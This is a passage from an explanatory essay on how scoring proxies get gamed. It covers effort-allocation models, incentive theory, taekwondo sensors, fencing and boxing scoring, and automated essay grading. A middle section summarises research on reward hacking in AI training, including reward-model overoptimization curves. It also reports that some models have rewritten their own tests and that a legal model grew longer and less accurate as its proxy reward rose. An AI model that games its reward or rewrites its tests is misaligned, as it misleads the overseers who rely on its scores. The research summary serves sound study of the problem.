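With *b* = 2, the best split is 5 and 5, which scores 2√5 + 2√5, or 8.94. A writer who puts everything into substance scores 2√10, or 6.32. The even split raises the score by about 41% but lowers quality from 3.16 to 2.24, or about 29%. With *b* = 1, the best split puts 8 into substance and 2 into the rest, which raises the score by about 12% and lowers quality by about 11%.

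| Weight on surface, *b* | Substance | Surface | Change in score | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 0.6 | +3% | −3% |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | +12% | −11% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | +41% | −29% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | +124% | −55% |

The ratio of surface to substance is proportional to the square of the weight *b*, so doubling *b* quadruples the ratio. A small weight on a bad proxy therefore does little harm here, and a designer who cannot remove the proxy may still gain a lot by halving its weight. Even *b* = 2, which treats the two features equally, lowers quality by more than a quarter.

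A check of the rankings could miss this loss completely. Suppose writers have different amounts of effort to spend and all choose the split that maximises their score. They all divide their effort in the same proportion, so the writer with the highest score still has the best essay. An organiser who compared scores with expert rankings would find perfect agreement, although every essay was 29% worse than its writer could have made it.

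The ranking goes wrong when only some writers play to the rule. With *b* = 2, a writer who has 6 units and splits them evenly scores 6.93, beating an honest writer with 10 units, who scores 6.32. The winning essay's quality is only 1.73, compared with 3.16 for the honest writer's. A contest can therefore be unfair while the trick is spreading and become fair again once everyone knows it, though with worse essays.

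The exact numbers depend on the curves. Because √*y* rises steeply from zero, some gaming raises the score however small *b* is. If surface effort instead earned a constant *c* points per unit, nobody would game the rule until *c* exceeded 1/√10, or about 0.32, the points earned by the last unit of substance. At *c* = 0.4, the writer would move 3.75 units to the surface, and quality would fall 21%. So a rule can work well for years and then fail suddenly after a small change in the weights, or after coaches find a way to produce the surface feature with slightly less effort.

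### When nobody can measure the important part

The essay judge above could at least measure substance. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), studies what happens when an important part of a job can't be measured. It discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, officials caught a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, giving her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

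In their starkest result, a contractor is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how careful or helpful the contractor is, and a job done without care is worth nothing. An hour spent on care tires the contractor as much as an hour spent on speed. The contractor will also do some work without a bonus.

Suppose the owner pays a bonus for finishing on time. An hour spent on speed then earns money and an hour spent on care earns nothing, so the contractor spends no time on care and the job becomes worthless. With a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer either and will divide the hours as the owner asks. Among contracts whose pay is a linear function of the measurement, the best is therefore a fixed wage, even if the measurement is accurate and the contractor doesn't mind risk.

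The conclusion softens if the tasks compete less directly. Let *B*₁ be the value of a little more effort on the measured task, *B*₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one, and *k* the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. The best bonus is then proportional to

*B*₁ − *k* *B*₂.

If unmeasured work is worth twice as much per unit as measured work, and each added unit of measured work displaces half a unit of it, the right bonus is zero. If more than half a unit is lost, the bonus should be negative. But some tasks help each other. If practising basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the loss *k* is negative, and Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a stronger incentive for the measured part.

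This result does not apply directly to a contest, which cannot pay everyone a fixed wage because somebody has to win. The nearest equivalents are giving the measurable part less weight or having human judges score the part that the machine misses. Competitors may also lack the contractor's willingness to work carefully without a bonus. A gymnast might care about artistry for its own sake, but one whose career depends on medals has a strong reason to drop whatever isn't scored.

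The evidence they cite is indirect. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff instead of independent agents, who work on commission. This fits the theory that poor measurement goes with weaker incentives, but it does not show how much effort a bonus diverts.

### When a scoring rule can make honest work pay

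Judges want some attempts to raise a score, such as studying for an exam. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a rule can direct people towards this kind of effort if the evaluator sees only the results.

"How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?" describes a student with a test and homework to complete. Studying improves both, cheating improves only the test, and copying answers from the internet improves only the homework. Suppose one unit of effort adds 3 to the test if spent cheating, 3 to the homework if spent copying, or 2 to each if spent studying. Studying is then the slower way to improve either mark alone. But matching one unit of studying takes two-thirds of a unit of cheating and two-thirds of a unit of copying, or four-thirds of a unit in total, so an honest student can still do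 better overall.

Whether this happens depends on the weights. Suppose marks rise in proportion to effort, and the test counts for a share *w* of the grade. A unit of effort earns 2 points if spent studying, whatever *w* is, 3*w* if spent cheating, and 3(1 − *w*) if spent copying. Studying earns the most when *w* is between one-third and two-thirds. If the teacher makes the test count for 80%, cheating earns 2.4 points and students stop studying, even though the test and homework haven't changed.

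If studying adds only 1 to each mark, no weights will lead the student to study. A third of a unit of cheating and a third of a unit of copying now match a unit of study, which leaves a third of a unit to raise the grade further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If no combination of other activities can match what the desired effort would produce while taking less effort, some weighted sum of the measured features makes the desired effort worthwhile. Their result covers every rule in which a higher measurement never lowers the score, so if all weighted sums fail, a more elaborate rule of that kind will fail too.

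This result implies that if a light tap and a powerful kick trigger the same taekwondo sensor, and the tap takes less effort, changing how many points the sensor awards will not make fighters kick harder. Officials need another measurement that distinguishes the two. The proposal after Tokyo to distinguish the sole of the foot from the instep would have provided one, at least for push kicks.

The proof assumes that people know the rule, respond to it perfectly and care only about their score. It also assumes that the designer knows how each activity affects each measurement, which is hard to know before the first competition. Real competitors differ, so the same weight may make studying worthwhile for a quick learner and copying worthwhile for a slow one. Keeping the weights secret would not reliably solve this, according to the paper, because information tends to leak out through the decisions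 themselves. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions. It studies people who may not fully understand the rule and who want a reasonable chance of passing a cut-off instead of the highest score, which better describes an exam with a pass mark.

### Whether any proxy is safe under unlimited pressure

An AI system in training may find behaviour that its designers never listed, so Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for a much stronger guarantee. They call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to behaviours whose true rewards differ.

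Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. Any change that raises the proxy score gains the owner at least 1 point from those two rooms and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning just the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

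The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can randomize its actions, because it can then rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time and never cleaning anything else gives an expected 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic 50% of the time and always cleaning the kitchen gives an expected 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When a system can choose freely among such probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so scores all behaviour equally. The result still holds if we consider only behaviour that already scores well on the proxy. However, for any finite list of behaviours that differ in what they do, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor an exact copy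 of the true ranking.

Athletes affect the odds of different results when they decide how much risk to take, and a scoring threshold can reverse the ranking of those choices. Suppose officials want the hardest kicks, but a sensor awards one point for any impact of 5 or more. A fighter who always hits at 5 scores on every kick. A fighter who hits at 4 half the time and at 9 the other half scores on only half of their kicks, even though their average impact is higher, at 6.5.

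Almost any practical scoring rule will fail this test, so a designer can learn only a limited amount from a failure. A rule fails if a harmful change exists, even if nobody is likely to find it. It also fails if the proxy undervalues something wonderful that nobody would find by chance. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable rule is far from certain to be hacked.

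*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking in a way that is closer to what a sports federation would want to know. Its baseline is ordinary behaviour, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict.

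The choice of baseline matters, as the essay example shows. Suppose writers used to put in only 4 units, all on substance, and produced essays of quality 2. A contest with *b* = 2 attracts 10 units, of which 5 go into substance, and quality rises to 2.24. By this definition there is no hacking, even though the same 10 units could have produced essays of quality 3.16 under a better rule.

### How far an AI system can push before quality falls

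In 2022, when reward models were already commonly used to train chatbots, Gao and colleagues measured how a proxy declines as answers are optimised against it. A reward model is an automated judge that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. Having people rate enough answers to draw precise curves would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised answers against these proxies.

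The researchers optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that its answers earn a higher proxy reward. Both methods move the answers away from what the original model would have written, and the researchers measured how far with a statistic called KL divergence. For best-of-*n* sampling, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

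If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* *d*) for best-of-*n*, and *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to each proxy, with different values for the two methods. The best-of-*n* score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then declines. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the best choice is to pick from about 150 answers, for a gain of 1. Picking from 60,000 leaves a gain of only 0.66, although the proxy's favourite looks better to the proxy than ever. The researchers had chosen the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve drawn through points they had already seen.

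Larger proxies were harder to exploit, and more training data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at about the same distance. That comparison covered only two model sizes, so it is weak evidence about today's much stronger systems.

Regressional failure cannot explain the decline if the errors follow a bell curve, because a higher proxy score would then always mean higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, as the answers moved away from those the proxy was trained on. They did not think their models were capable of adversarial failure, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. Some models have since rewritten their own tests, which suggests that the warning was justified.

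Later work has confirmed that quality can rise and then fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found this pattern in accuracy as *n* increased in best-of-*n* sampling on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. This test scored answers without having another model stand in for the human, so the pattern does not depend on that setup. Making the selection more pessimistic about unfamiliar answers removed the decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar deterioration in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

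The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the damage, but each round helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar pattern. Under simplifying assumptions, *k* rounds of retraining improve the result by an amount proportional to log *k*, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a rule, missing from the older formulas, for how much pressure a given amount of data supports. They propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the divergence *K* or the logarithm of the number of comparisons *M*, whichever is smaller. This closely fits their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters. When data are the limit, doubling the gain means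 quadrupling log *M*, which would take a designer from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Beyond some point, then, collecting more judgements is an impractical way to make a judge withstand more pressure. Like the 2022 study, this one treats a model's preferences as the truth, so it doesn't test how well that model represents people.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality, besides rising and then falling, could improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The pattern depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. For example, a judge that gives every answer two points too many still ranks them all correctly, so competitors cannot exploit that error however hard they optimise.

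*Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of a model trained on legal questions, reports what looks more like a decline from the start. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. A developer who expected the early gains of the 2022 curves and planned to stop training at the peak could not have done so, because the peak had already passed or never existed.

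### Questions to ask before approving a rule

Designers rarely know the curves and constants in these models, but they can still ask what the easiest way to gain a point is and whether it improves the performance. In the essay example with *b* = 2, a writer who has put everything into substance can move a tenth of a unit to the surface, losing 0.03 points and gaining 0.63, but the essay gets slightly worse. Designers can find such problems without calculus by asking an experienced coach or student, who can usually say where the easy points are.

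The answer may change once everyone has taken the easy points. What would competitors do next? How far could they push the feature that earns the most points, and has anyone seen performances that extreme? If an AI system is being judged, how many attempts will it get?

Other questions concern what the rule leaves out. Does anything essential earn no points, and does it compete for the same training time? Could a competitor produce the same measurements as an excellent performance with less effort and without performing well? If so, changing the weights will not help, and the designer needs to measure something else.

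The easiest way for Black to recover the lost 0.6 might be to straighten her hips, which would give the judges a better layout. But it might be easier to switch to a vault on which nobody disputes the body position, which could earn back the points without changing her layout.

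## What fighters did when sensors and counters kept the score

Gymnasts such as Ellie Black are still working out how to respond to cameras that measure their hips. Taekwondo fighters have trained for electronic sensors since 2009, and both they and the officials have changed what they do several times. Fencing and amateur boxing have also had to change the way their equipment counts hits.

### Scoring by eye

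Before the sensors, corner judges pressed a button when they saw a kick land with "trembling shock", the phrase that taekwondo's representatives could not define for the International Olympic Committee. Fighters usually earned points with a powerful rear-leg kick. Front-leg kicks travel a shorter distance and usually hit less hard, and Moenig reports that they scored less often.

Matches under this standard were not always good to watch. By the 1980s many fighters had adopted a passive strategy, and most of the action came near the end of three three-minute rounds. Juan Moreno, the Olympic medallist and coach, told Asia Times that people exaggerate how good the old style was, and recalled stand-offs and frequent falls. The passive strategy may have been an adaptation to the human judges, since it made sense to wait for one good opportunity if they credited only hard, clean kicks.

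Disputes over points were a more serious threat to the sport. Philstar's *At Rio, taekwondo departs from origins as Korean martial art* reports that officials overturned the result of one match at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. World Taekwondo's *Game Changers* (2016), the governing body's own history, describes the sensors as the main reform that followed. They were supposed to remove human error and show every point to the crowd immediately. Neither aim required a new definition of a good kick, and the federation doesn't seem to have settled on one before it bought the equipment.

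### What the sensors decide

The sensors alone determine whether contact between sock and body protector reaches the threshold for that division. Before a competition, the referee chair tells a technician which levels to set, and these stay fixed for the whole event. Nobody can overrule a registered point just because the kick looked weak or clumsy, but the referee can cancel points that followed a prohibited act.

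Corner judges still award the extra points for turning kicks, in which the fighter spins before striking, and assess punches. The current point values come from World Taekwondo's *Amendment Proposal to the WT Competition Rules and Interpretations*, in force since January 2026, and a second set of amendments that took effect in June.

| Action | Points in 2026 | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
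| Punch to the trunk | 1 | Judges, with a glove sensor where the event uses one |
| Kick to the trunk | 2 | Sensors |
| Kick to the head | 3 | Sensors, with limited video review |
| Turning kick to the trunk | 4 | Sensors for 2 points, judges for the other 2 |
| Turning kick to the head | 6 | Sensors for 3 points, judges for the other 3 |
| Penalty against the opponent | 1, or 2 for passivity in the last ten seconds of a round | Referee |

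The January amendments also allow a match to run with a single corner judge if sensors cover the trunk, head and gloves. That judge alone can then decide half the value of the highest-scoring kick in the sport, even though officials introduced the system because people distrusted the judges. The judge can add the bonus only after the sensors have registered the kick.

### From the back leg to the front

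Moenig counted kicks in the finals of four men's weight divisions at the 2007 world championships, which used conventional protectors, and in four similar finals in 2015, which used sensors. Each set of finals had eight fighters.

| | 2007 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Front-leg kicks per fighter | 5.5 | 78.8 |
| Back-leg kicks per fighter | 24.5 | 27.1 |
| Front-leg share of all kicks | 18% | 74% |
| Fighters who used the front leg more | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

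Moenig concludes that front-leg kicks had mostly replaced back-leg ones. The averages do not quite show this, because the number of back-leg kicks rose slightly while the total more than tripled. But three fighters who each made over fifty back-leg kicks raised the 2015 average. The other five made between 5 and 18, whereas seven of the eight finalists in 2007 made at least 19. So most of the later finalists gave up much of their back-leg kicking, while a few kept it and added front-leg kicks.

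The sample is small, and Moenig chose the matches partly because complete recordings were on YouTube. He also warns that it had become hard to tell what counts as a kick, because modern fighters lift the front knee to block, hold the leg in the air and kick several times without putting the foot down. He counted kicks even when the leg did not fully extend, which probably inflates the 2015 totals. But this could not plausibly account for a change from 5.5 to 78.8, and the direction is the same for nearly every fighter.

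The counts cover attempts, so they do not show which kicks scored. Moenig argues that fighters used push kicks and side kicks with the front leg because these were the easiest and safest way to score on the body protector. They reach the opponent sooner and leave the attacker open to fewer counterattacks. He cites a 2013 study by Ramazanoglu, which found that one common brand of protector gave points even for low impact forces. Once a weak kick scored as much as a strong one, fighters gained nothing from the extra effort and risk of a rear-leg kick, so the effort model in the previous section would predict a shift to front-leg kicks.

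Critics called the result "foot fencing". Two fighters stood close together with their front legs raised, jabbing and blocking, and much of the old footwork and feinting disappeared.

Some fighters found kicks that were not in any textbook. In the monkey kick, an athlete at close range swings the leg inwards and taps the protector with the inner edge of the foot. An Iranian finalist used it heavily in 2015, but Moenig did not count it, so his figures understate how much that fighter was doing to score. Others hooked the foot round the opponent in a donkey kick, or kicked backwards without turning the upper body, which made the kick little more than a tap. Korean referees began to penalise the monkey kick and deduct the points the sensors had registered, and Moenig thought every competition should do the same.

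The sensors may also have changed who succeeds. In a full-contact match, a shorter fighter can make up for a lack of reach with strength. If a touch is enough, reach matters more, and weight divisions then favor thin fighters, who can have longer legs at the same weight. Radik Isayev, who made 98 front-leg kicks and 5 back-leg kicks in his 2015 final, was over two metres tall in a division with a limit of 87 kg. Moenig knew of no statistics on height and success. But World Taekwondo conceded in 2016 that the modern game "favors tall, skinny players", and it had little reason to say so unless it was true.

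### How much of this the sensors caused

In the years when sensors were adopted, officials also shortened the rounds, shrank the competition area, added a rule against stalling, gave more points for head kicks and turning kicks, and allowed coaches to ask for video replays. A comparison of matches before and after 2009 therefore measures the combined effect of the sensors and these other changes.

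Fighters used light kicks to the head more because of video replays than because of the sensors. When replays began in 2009, tournament officials advised judges to award points for any contact between foot and head, because nobody can tell from a screen how hard a kick landed. The 2013 rules explicitly awarded points when any part of the foot touched the opponent's head. Electronic headgear did not arrive until 2014 and 2015. It had a force threshold, but officials set it so low that "a touch is enough", according to a former world champion who worked for an equipment maker.

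A Chinese study of an earlier period supports this order of events. Zhang, Gao and Dou (2014), in *Characteristics of points lost in Taekwondo competitions under the new rules*, compared points conceded at the 2008 Olympics and the 2011 world championships. By 2011, points lost to head kicks had risen rapidly and exceeded those lost to trunk kicks. Only the body protectors were electronic that year, so headgear sensors cannot explain the rise. The video policy and the higher value of a head kick are more likely causes, but they also changed together, so their effects cannot be separated in this study.

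The evidence that sensors changed how fighters fought is strongest for front-leg kicks to the trunk. The points table didn't distinguish between the legs, and human judges had mostly ignored weak kicks to the body, so the obvious explanation is the change in what counted as contact. Even here, the sensors sped up the spread of a technique that fighters already used. Fighters in Korea used front-leg push kicks like a boxer's jab in the late 1980s, and the American champion Steven Lopez had built his style around them by the 2004 Olympics.

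The large increase in kicks is harder to attribute. A smaller ring and penalties for inactivity would make fighters kick more often under any scoring system, though they would not obviously make fighters change legs. Separating the causes would require comparing fighters under otherwise identical rules, some scored by sensors and some by human judges. Smaller tournaments may have provided such a comparison by accident in the years when only some could afford the equipment.

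### What coaches think of the trade

Officials introduced the sensors to make scoring fair, and critics concede that they helped a lot. Zhang and colleagues found that points for kicks outside the valid scoring area had disappeared by 2011. Human judges had awarded these points by mistake, and the new equipment eliminated the errors.

World Taekwondo described the 2012 and 2016 Olympics as free of controversy. The organiser was judging its own events, but Moenig also observed that disputes fell sharply. The improvement was limited to scoring, since sensors don't affect who picks the team or hands out coaching jobs. Steven Capener, a former fighter and an academic in Seoul, told Asia Times that the Korean authorities received 742 corruption complaints about taekwondo between 2014 and 2017, when the sensors were already standard.

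It is also plausible that the old style would have faded without the sensors. Gary Hall, performance director of the British team, thought that spectacular knockouts had been common in the 1980s and 1990s because professional Koreans were fighting amateurs, and that they became rare as other countries caught up. The federation's president, Chungwon Choue, noted that eight countries won gold at the London Games, which fits Hall's explanation as well as it fits the idea that the sensors gave outsiders a fairer chance.

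Moenig, Kim and colleagues later asked coaches about Moenig's criticisms in an anonymous survey, reported in *An Update on the Rule and Scoring Equipment Modification Issues*. The respondents were present and former national team coaches and Korean school and university coaches. Most preferred the sensors to human judging, despite the harm to technique. Most also found the rules too complicated, yet the coaches strongly supported giving different points for different kicks, which adds to the complexity.

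This result went against Moenig's published position, so he had no motive to produce it, and the coaches answered anonymously, so they had little reason to flatter the federation. However, anyone coaching at this level has succeeded under the present system or at least come to accept it. The people most likely to object, such as fighters who left the sport after their style stopped winning, were not in the sample. The survey shows that experts will accept worse technique in exchange for scores they can trust, but not that they had to choose between the two.

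### Repairs up to 2026

For many years officials mostly changed how many points kicks earned, instead of raising the force threshold until weak kicks stopped scoring. Before the 2016 Olympics they added an extra point for any kick in which the fighter turns his or her back. Spinning kicks are difficult and easy to see, so the extra point rewarded something the sensors could not detect. But a spinning kick can still be light, and the fighter is exposed for a moment while turning away. Jay Park, the Canadian coach, said that his daughter Skylar still used her spinning kicks but that they had become riskier.

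The bonus works only if it outweighs this risk. Until the end of 2025, a turning kick to the head earned 5 points and an ordinary one 3, so, ignoring counterattacks, the turning kick was worth trying if its chance of landing was more than 60% of the ordinary kick's. The January 2026 rules made every turning kick worth twice as much as an ordinary one, which raised the head kick to 6 points and lowered that threshold to 50%. Trunk kicks already earned 4 and 2, so their values didn't change. World Taekwondo said it wanted to make the scoring easier to understand. Only a larger increase would have changed many fighters' plans.

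After 2016, penalties targeted the unwanted behaviour directly. Referees could punish a fighter for lifting a leg to block, or for holding or waving it in the air for more than three seconds. They also stopped giving warnings first, so every offence carried a full-point penalty. Moenig feared that penalties would begin to decide matches, and called this "the worst of all possible outcomes". The Korean coach Kim Sei Hyeok suggested removing the sensors from the soles of the socks so that push kicks would no longer score. Moenig considered both this idea and the penalties superficial fixes that left the sport dependent on its sensors.

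By 2019 the federation had made the mat octagonal and was penalising fighters for falling, retreating over the boundary and refusing to fight. Asia Times described all eight finals at that year's Grand Prix in Chiba as exciting, and reported that one, which ringside officials called superb, won a rare standing ovation. A single good event is weak evidence, particularly when some of the praise came from the sport's own officials. Moenig's counts stop in 2015, before most of these changes, so they cannot show whether fighters returned to kicking with the back leg.

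The match format also changed. Under the old system, points from all three rounds were added together, so a fighter with a large lead could defend it for the rest of the match. In the best-of-three system, the score resets each round, and the first fighter to win two rounds wins the match. For *Exploring the training plan by revising the rules of Taekwondo competition*, Kim surveyed athletes and instructors, who thought the new format demanded more active attacking, especially in close matches. This is plausible, but the survey recorded what people said about their tactics and did not measure them.

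A fighter can still protect a small lead at the end of a round, but the penalty for doing so used to be too small. Stepping over the boundary gave the opponent one point, while staying and taking a kick to the trunk gave them two. A fighter who wanted only to limit the points lost was therefore better off stepping out whenever the kick had a better than even chance of landing. Since June 2026, World Taekwondo has given the opponent two points when a fighter crosses the line, falls or runs away in the last ten seconds. Stepping out now gives away as many points as the kick, so it no longer helps against an ordinary attack to the trunk. It still helps against a turning kick to the head, which is worth six points, if the chance of being hit is above one in three.

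Under the same amendments, a referee stops a round when one fighter leads by 15 points, up from 12. The document doesn't include a reason, but two turning head kicks now total 12 points, so those kicks alone could have ended a round under the old limit.

The most important fix of 2026 concerns kicks to the head. In 2012 officials deliberately dropped the impact requirement for these kicks to protect fighters, but the new rule awards points only for a kick "with a proper level of impact". A light touch that scores, which World Taekwondo once intended, is now a false pass. The rule gives no figure for the proper level, so it depends on how the sensors are set. If technicians keep the headgear as sensitive as it was in 2017, scoring will not change. If they raise the threshold, fighters will have to kick each other in the head harder to score. The threshold should be published in either case.

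At the same time, coaches lost the right to request a replay when electronic headgear fails to register a head kick. *The impact of the instant video replay session on the contest process* (2025) found that at the Paris Olympics, before this change, reviews requested by coaches led to points in 85 rounds, or 44% of the rounds that had a review. Some of those reviews probably concerned fouls, so the figure is not the headgear's error rate. The restriction follows from the new criterion, since a camera can show contact but not force.

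A referee can still ask for a replay, but only after starting a count because the kick visibly hurt the opponent. USA Taekwondo's *2026 Rules & Interpretation* (2026) lists the signs of a hurt opponent, which include staggering, bleeding and a fall. This protects against the most embarrassing failures to score a valid kick, but a clean, fairly hard kick will now earn no points if the headgear misses it and the opponent isn't visibly hurt.

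Coaches received a different remedy for faulty equipment, a green technical card that lets them demand a test of the sensors or challenge what USA Taekwondo's *April 2026 Rules Update* (2026) calls "phantom points". They keep the card whatever the outcome, but their fighter receives a penalty if the request is unfounded.

For punches, officials have adopted something close to the combination of sensors and human judges that Moenig recommended for the whole sport. Where fighters wear sensing gloves, a punch scores only if the sensor detects enough force and the judges confirm that it was accurate. Requiring both reduces false passes but increases false fails. If a sensor catches 90% of good punches and the judges independently catch 80%, only 72% will score. A punch is worth only one point, so trying the idea there carries little risk.

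Referees can also soften a rule without any change to its text. Taekwondo Canada (2026) told its members that referees would penalise clear actions such as falling or crossing the line, but would not be strict about grabbing and pushing. A fighter who reads only the rulebook would misjudge which actions are likely to be penalised.

Sensors and replays restored confidence in the scores, and no later change has undone that. But the federation has changed the rules about once or twice a year since 2009 to improve the style of fighting, and in 2026 it was still adding penalties for passivity and an impact requirement, which suggests that the earlier changes had not been enough.

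### Fencing and the length of a touch

Foil fencing solved a similar problem by changing what its equipment measured. A foil has a flexible blade with a spring-loaded button at the tip, and a touch counts if the button is pressed against the opponent's torso, front or back. Fencers found they could whip the blade so it bent over a defender's guard and the tip landed on the shoulder or back, a move called the flick. The flick scored because the scoring box accepted contacts lasting between 1 and 5 milliseconds. Traditionalists objected that nobody could wound an opponent that way.

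After the 2004 Olympics, the International Fencing Federation raised the contact time needed to register a hit to about 14 milliseconds. A straight thrust usually presses the button for longer than a glancing flick, so duration distinguishes the two better than force alone would. Flicks became harder and rarer, but a well-aimed one can still land squarely enough to register, and fencers complained that some ordinary thrusts no longer did.

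The federation also shortened the lockout time, the period after one fencer's hit during which the other can still register one, from 750 to 300 milliseconds. If both hits register, the referee awards the touch to the fencer who had the right of way, roughly the one who was attacking or had just parried. Under the longer limit, a fencer with the right of way could take a slow, winding route to the target and still win the point. Now a quick hit by the opponent can stop a slow reply from registering, even when the reply would have had the right of way. This made speed more valuable for all fencers, including those who had never used a flick. Because the federation changed both settings together, it is hard to tell which change caused which effect, as in taekwondo.

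### Boxing and the one-second window

Amateur boxing kept human judges and automated only the counting. At the 1988 Olympics in Seoul, the judges gave a gold medal to the South Korean Park Si-hun over the American Roy Jones Jr., who had landed far more punches. The sport's federation responded with a computer scoring system, first used at the Olympics in 1992. Five judges each had a red and a blue button, and for most of the time the system was in use, a punch scored only if at least three of them pressed the same button within about one second.

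This made it hard for a single corrupt judge to invent points. It also favored punches that are easier to see. If, hypothetically, each judge independently records a clean jab to the head 80% of the time, the chance that at least three of five do so is 94%. If each records a body punch at close range 30% of the time, the chance that it scores is 16%. A single judge is less than three times as likely to record the jab as the body punch, but the agreement rule makes the jab almost six times as likely to score. When the boxers' bodies hide a punch from three judges, it cannot score.

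Rapid combinations also scored poorly, because judges could not press a button for each of four punches thrown in a second. Critics commonly complained that boxers learned to land single, visible punches from a distance, neglected body punches, and moved away once they were ahead. The agreement rule gives good reason to believe this, but the complaint rests mainly on observations by coaches and commentators, not on a count like Moenig's.

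The federation abandoned the system in 2013 and adopted the professional method, in which each judge gives 10 points to the winner of a round and usually 9 to the loser. Judges could again give credit for body punches, combinations and control of the fight, which no button had recorded, but they could also favour a boxer more easily. At the 2016 Olympics in Rio, the federation sent several judges home during the tournament because of disputed decisions.

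## Grading essays and exam answers by machine

Educational testing has moved from human judgment toward machine scoring. ETS began scoring essays with e-rater in 1999, and programs now mark essays and short answers in language tests, admissions tests and school exams. Amateur boxing went the other way, giving up punch counts after about two decades and returning to asking judges who had won the round. Essays have no obvious equivalent of a punch, so the designers of scoring programs first had to decide what to count.

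### How a feature-based grader works

Ellis Page, a pioneer of essay grading by computer, was already relying on proxies in 1966. A computer could not measure how aptly a student chose words, but it could calculate the proportion of words that were not on a list of common ones. Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at MIT and has campaigned against automated essay grading for years, argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that the field has hardly moved beyond this idea.

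Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version of e-rater with ten features. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two measure structure, two measure how rare and how long the words are, and two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same question. The comparison uses word frequencies and ignores word order.

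The program then combines the features into a score:

*S* = *a* + *b* Σ *wᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*)/*σᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the essay's value on feature *i*, and *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are that feature's average and standard deviation across many essays. The weights *wᵢ* usually come from a regression, which finds the weights that best predict human raters' scores, but experts can also set them by hand. The constants *a* and *b* rescale the result so that the machine's scores have the same average and spread as a human rater's.

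Attali and Burstein designed the features to be relatively independent of essay length, but length still affects the error rates. Because many essays contain no errors of a given kind, the program adds 1 to each error count before dividing by the number of words. An error-free essay of 250 words therefore has a rate of 1 in 250, and one of 500 words has a rate of 1 in 500, so the longer essay gets a better value for grammar.

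The structural features have the same problem. Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2011), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater® and Humans*, define organisation as the number of discourse elements, such as a thesis or a supporting point, and development as their average length. Multiplying the two gives roughly the length of the essay. Organisation and development generally received the largest weights in the 2006 version of e-rater. The two features that compared an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the topic made up only 15% of the total weight on average.

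### Agreement with human raters

Developers usually defend a grader by showing that it agrees with people, and e-rater has done well by this measure. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005), in *E-rater® as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, report a study of 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. The researchers used scores from one sitting to predict the total that human raters gave for the other. With one human rater per essay, the prediction was within half a point 72.9% of the time. Adding a second human rater raised this to 76.6%, and adding e-rater instead raised it to 77.7%.

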